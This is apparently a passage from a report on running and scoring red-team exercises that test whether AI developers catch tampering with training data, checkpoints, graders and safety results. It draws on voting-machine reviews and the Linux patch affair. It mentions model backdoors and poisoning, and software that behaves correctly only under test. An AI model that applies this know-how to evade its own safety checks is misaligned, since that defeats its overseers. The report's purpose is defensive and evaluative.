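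Whenever the defenders report a suspicious item, the referee also publishes a hash of their report, so they can't later read the red team's description and turn a vague complaint about a slow training run into an accusation against a particular file. Before the exercise begins, the developer should also submit its list of normal checks, its detection deadlines and its rules on who may approve a change.

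A red team could still submit many descriptions and later reveal only the flattering ones, so the referee has to keep and open all of them. The defenders could also count the published hashes to learn how many changes to look for. To prevent this, the referee can hash the whole record with a new random number each day and publish the result at the same hour, even if the record hasn't changed.

### Logs and a clean copy

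A matching hash proves that nobody rewrote the description, but the description could have been false from the start. The referee therefore needs logs that neither side controls. These should record every file change, promotion and alert, and go straight to write-once storage. For a stored file, the referee can also compute the hash before and after the attempt. If the two hashes match, the red team didn't alter the file and the attempt doesn't count.

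Almost any harmless edit can test a hash check, because the check flags one changed character just as it would a backdoor. Data filters are harder to test because they evaluate content, so letting harmless text through isn't a failure. The planted text has to resemble real poison without doing much damage, like the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues used. Even then, it should go only into a model that no customer will use.

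Before the exercise, the referee copies everything the red team may alter, checks the copies against the developer's signed records and stores them offline. Afterwards, the referee restores the originals and confirms their hashes. Staff must also use the logs to find and delete every dataset and checkpoint made from an altered item. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests using red-team exercises to test whether a system can return to normal.

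A test of the release stage must also keep the altered file from reaching customers. The referee can count the file as promoted once it passes the developer's last check, and then block its release. The few people who operate this block know about the exercise, so they mustn't take part in the defence.

### Two teams for two kinds of work

Banerjee and Aarne would divide their exercise between two kinds of testers, because few teams can both break into a network and corrupt a model. The Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies would set up the programme. Intelligence-community teams would try to get into training data stores, computing clusters and development pipelines. Private firms would attempt the tampering, starting with access provided by the organisers. Banerjee and Aarne name Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits as candidates.

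The firms would work on separate computing clusters, with a replica of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints. In the first rounds they would have every advantage, including full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. The organisers would remove these advantages in later rounds to find the point at which the defenders start to detect and block the attacks. If a developer catches the firms only once they no longer know how its filters work, its defence depends heavily on keeping the filters secret. The later rounds would need new testers because the first ones would remember what they had seen.

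Banerjee and Aarne have doubts about how realistic a replica would be. They are also uncertain how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, because post-training may remove the poison. A developer could take a small model through every stage of training, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor was more effective in larger models, so a small replica might understate the danger.

The government's part wouldn't necessarily need a new law. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care. Its strictest option for AI, which Congress would have to create, includes independent government penetration testing. But the paper also suggests giving developers more voluntary access to government testers, and NSPM-11 already allows joint exercises with willing companies.

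### What a divided attack leaves untested

Suppose the intelligence teams reach the training data in three attempts out of ten, and the firms, starting with access to it, plant an undetected change in five out of ten. Multiplying the two rates gives a 15% chance that the whole attack succeeds, but this estimate is valid only if the firms started with the same kind of access that the intelligence teams gained. If the intelligence teams never had more than a contractor's login for an hour, and the firms had an administrator's for a month, the true chance could be far lower.

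Defenders may also do better against a complete attack because they can connect its parts. A strange login on Monday might lead someone to examine an odd file more closely on Thursday, but in a divided exercise the staff see only one of these clues. A divided exercise can also overestimate the defenders, because a real intruder learns useful things on the way in that the firms would not, such as which manager approves datasets without reading them.

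*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends attacking the points where AI components connect to other systems, since each may be a weakness. An exercise split between two teams is likely to skip one such point, where a stolen login becomes permission to alter a dataset. The organisers could partly fix this by having the first team list exactly what access it gained and for how long. The second team would then start at least one round with only that access. A small mixed team could also attempt one complete attack, even if it isn't the best at either half.

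### California's voting machines

Tests of voting systems offer a good precedent for scoring tampering when no data is stolen. In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, hired University of California computer scientists to attack three voting systems that the state had already certified. *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, gives the definition of a compromise. It included "tampering or error that could cause incorrect recording, tabulation, tallying or reporting of votes" and changes to the system's audit data. A team could therefore succeed without taking any data or touching a real election.

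The rules assumed that an attacker would know every detail of the system, including its source code, and might be an insider. The teams worked in a secure facility, and Bishop's (2007) plan kept computers with sensitive material off the internet. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) concluded that the teams could compromise all three systems. Vigna and colleagues got past the Sequoia system's physical and software protections in about four weeks, although an earlier evaluation for Alameda County had called the system "inherently secure".

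Critics called the tests in California's voting machine review unrealistic. Blaze, who led the review of Sequoia's source code, disagreed. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes him as saying that the teams hadn't cheated and had succeeded because the built-in protections didn't work properly. That is a good answer to a claim that the machines were secure. However, the teams deliberately ignored safeguards outside the machines, such as county procedures, and nobody was defending the machines against them. The review showed that someone could alter a machine, but it couldn't measure how often election staff would notice. A test on a replica training pipeline that nobody is defending would have the same limitation.

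Vigna and colleagues also built altered software that could detect when a machine was in its pre-election test mode, count correctly during the test, and then introduce errors in the real vote. Rivest and Wack had warned about this possibility a year earlier. It also gives an AI developer reason to test its checks during ordinary work, and the referee reason to distrust any result reported by a machine the red team has controlled.

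*EVoting* (Horning, 2007) quotes Bishop's warning that seals protect a voting machine only if somebody checks that the tape is intact and carries the right serial number, because an attacker may have bought the same tape. Somebody also has to check a checkpoint's hash for it to offer any protection. Bishop called the findings a "lower bound", since the teams had only about five weeks and probably missed other flaws. A referee should therefore publish how long an exercise lasted.

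The choice of testers also limited what the review could find. A post on Election Updates, a blog hosted by Caltech, complained that every team member was a computer scientist and that the reports hardly discussed attacks on paper ballots or voting by post. Tampering tests could miss attacks in a similar way if all the testers are engineers and nobody tries to persuade a manager to approve a bad file.

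On 3 August 2007, within weeks of the tests, Bowen responded to the review by tightening the conditions for using the systems, according to the California Secretary of State. The state published the main findings but kept the details of the attacks in confidential reports. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of their exercises and sharing only anonymised lessons, to avoid helping attackers. California's approach suggests that the verdict on a developer could be published without revealing the attack methods.

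In *Risks of E-voting*, Bishop and Wagner (2007) also concluded that without audits there may be no way to rebut a suspicion of tampering. An AI developer would face this problem if someone accused it of releasing a model that still contained the testers' changes. It could answer with the sealed descriptions and the hashes of the restored files.

### The unannounced Linux patches

A test on people who haven't agreed to it can do lasting damage, even if they pass. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to see whether reviewers would accept the changes. *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering* (Lu, 2021) quotes the report on the affair by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board.

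The board found that the reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid change. It listed five submissions, one of which the researchers described as a real fix unrelated to the study. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts only the other four and acknowledges that one of them was valid. The researchers had meant that change to introduce a flaw but misunderstood the code, so the reviewer was right to accept it. Their paper presented it as an incorrect change. A referee must therefore check that each seeded alteration is what the red team thinks it is, or a correct decision by the defenders could count as a failure.

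In April 2021, University of Minnesota researchers sent more poor-quality changes to the Linux developers. The researchers said these were honest attempts, but the developers no longer believed them. The developers stopped accepting the university's work and reviewed 435 earlier contributions. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. According to a comment on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for helping.

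If someone the Linux developers trusted had held a sealed list of the experiment's contributions, the developers could have avoided much of this work. The board also objected to the waste of reviewers' time. One reviewer had patiently explained to an apparent beginner how to correct a change the sender knew was bad. Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* quotes the researchers' apology for using the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission".

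A red team can get permission for a test and still surprise the staff. In the same online discussion, readers compared the experiment with the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. A senior person authorises those emails, and employees have usually agreed to such monitoring as a condition of work. An AI developer's management can consent in the same way and tell staff that exercises take place, without saying when. Suppliers and contractors have to give their own consent before the red team touches their systems. The developer should also promise not to punish anyone who misses a change, since people who fear for their jobs may report everything.

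One reader objected that an intelligence agency could have sent the same flawed changes without admitting it, and probably nobody would have spotted them. This is a good reason to test without warning the reviewers, but the researchers could have gotten permission from the project's leaders first.

### How to calculate the score

If the developer fails when it promotes an unauthorised change and doesn't detect it by the deadline, the red team's chance of success has two parts:

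chance of success = chance that the developer promotes the change × chance that a promoted change stays undetected until the deadline

The referee estimates the red team's success rate by multiplying two shares. The first is the share of all seeded alterations that the developer promoted. The second is the share of those promoted alterations that nobody identified and took out of use in time. If the developer promotes half of the alterations and fails to identify and remove a fifth of those in time, the red team succeeds with one alteration in ten.

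The two parts of the score call for different fixes. A developer that promotes two of eight changes and misses both has the same overall score, 25%, as one that promotes five and misses two. The first developer keeps more bad files out but catches none of those that get through, so it should check files again after promotion. The second mainly needs stricter checks before promotion.

This score doesn't count false alarms, so defenders who reported every item as altered would get a perfect result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that judging a detector requires four counts. Here they would be altered items caught, altered items missed, unaltered items wrongly flagged and unaltered items correctly accepted. The referee should also follow a set of unaltered items through the same checks and publish the share that the defenders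 wrongly report as altered.

The defenders shouldn't know how many alterations to expect. If they knew there were eight, they could stop searching after finding eight, which they couldn't do with a real intruder. They could also report the eight strangest files without good evidence against any of them. The referee should vary the number between exercises and include some periods with no alterations.

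### An exercise with eight alterations

In a hypothetical six-week exercise, a red team tests a developer that is post-training a small model for internal use. Management has agreed to the exercise, but the staff doing the work don't know about it. The red team starts with a contractor's login and plants eight alterations. The referee tracks the altered items along with 40 unaltered ones. After each altered item is promoted, the defenders have seven days to identify it and stop using it.

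| Seeded alteration | Did the developer promote it or something made with it? | Did the defenders detect it in time? | Did the red team succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for a stored checkpoint | No, its hash didn't match | Not needed | No |
| Edited file in an approved dataset | No, its hash didn't match | Not needed | No |
| Changed setting in the training code | No, the second approver refused it | Not needed | No |
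| Altered model on an internal server | Yes | Yes, a routine hash check found it the next day | No |
| Weakened data filter | Yes | Yes, planted bad samples exposed it on day three | No |
| Altered grader | Yes | Yes, an engineer traced odd scores to it on day five | No |
| Examples added to a dataset before its approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety result changed from fail to pass | Yes | No, staff dismissed the alert as a database error | Yes |

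The developer promoted five of the eight alterations, or 62.5%, and missed two of those five, or 40%. The red team's success rate is

5/8 × 2/5 = 2/8 = 25%

The defenders also wrongly reported two of the 40 unaltered items, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The developer fails on tampering because it promoted two unauthorised changes and didn't detect them by the deadline. If the red team also tried to copy the weights and couldn't, the developer passes on theft. The referee opens the sealed descriptions, restores the clean copies and deletes the model, which staff had partly trained on altered data. The developer now knows to protect datasets before approval and to treat unexplained changes in test results as possible attacks.

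The dismissed alert doesn't count as detection, because the defenders' report mentioned a database error and named no altered record. The hash of the report, published the day they made it, shows that the wording hasn't changed since. Without the hash, the parties would argue about this kind of result, because the defenders did see something and might say they had noticed the altered safety result.

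A rule that one undetected change is enough to fail makes the verdict depend on how many changes the red team tries. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

With 20 attempted changes, the chance of failing rises to 64%. A developer that agrees to a more thorough test is therefore more likely to fail, even with equally good defences. The parties should fix the number of attempts in advance, without telling the defenders, and publish it with the verdict. Otherwise developers would have a reason to choose the shortest test.

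The 25% is also a very rough estimate. With two successes in eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 65%. The exercise proves that these two weaknesses exist, but it provides little evidence of how often a future attack would succeed.

### How little ten out of ten proves

A perfect result is also easy to overrate. Suppose the defenders catch all ten alterations in an exercise, either by blocking them or by identifying them in time. If they really miss a share m of such changes, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

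m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In a test with ten alterations, defenders who miss 26% of changes on average would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

| Alterations, all caught | Highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from an operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them that after n patients without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. This rule works for more than about 30 patients. For 59 patients it gives 5.1%, very close to the exact answer.

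These figures are valid only if the alterations are independent and representative of what real attackers would do, and neither condition is easy to meet. If a red team swaps 59 checkpoints and the same hash check catches them all, it has tested one check 59 times. The result doesn't show whether the site would detect poisoned data or an intruder who can disable the check.

The referee should report results for each kind of alteration separately, because an attacker looks for the weakest defence. A developer that catches every swapped checkpoint but no poisoned datasets might have a respectable average detection rate, yet a competent attacker would poison a dataset. To show a miss rate below 5% for each of the eight kinds in the exercise above, the red team would need to make 59 alterations of each kind, or 472 in total, and the defenders would have to catch every one.

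Some attempts take much more effort than others. A program can alter hundreds of stored files and check the response automatically, so 59 or even 299 attempts are feasible. Persuading an employee to approve a bad dataset may take weeks, and a red team might manage it only three times in an exercise. Even if the defenders caught all three, their true miss rate for that kind of attack could be as high as 63%. Combining results from several years would help only if the defences stayed much the same, and a developer that learns from its tests will keep changing them.
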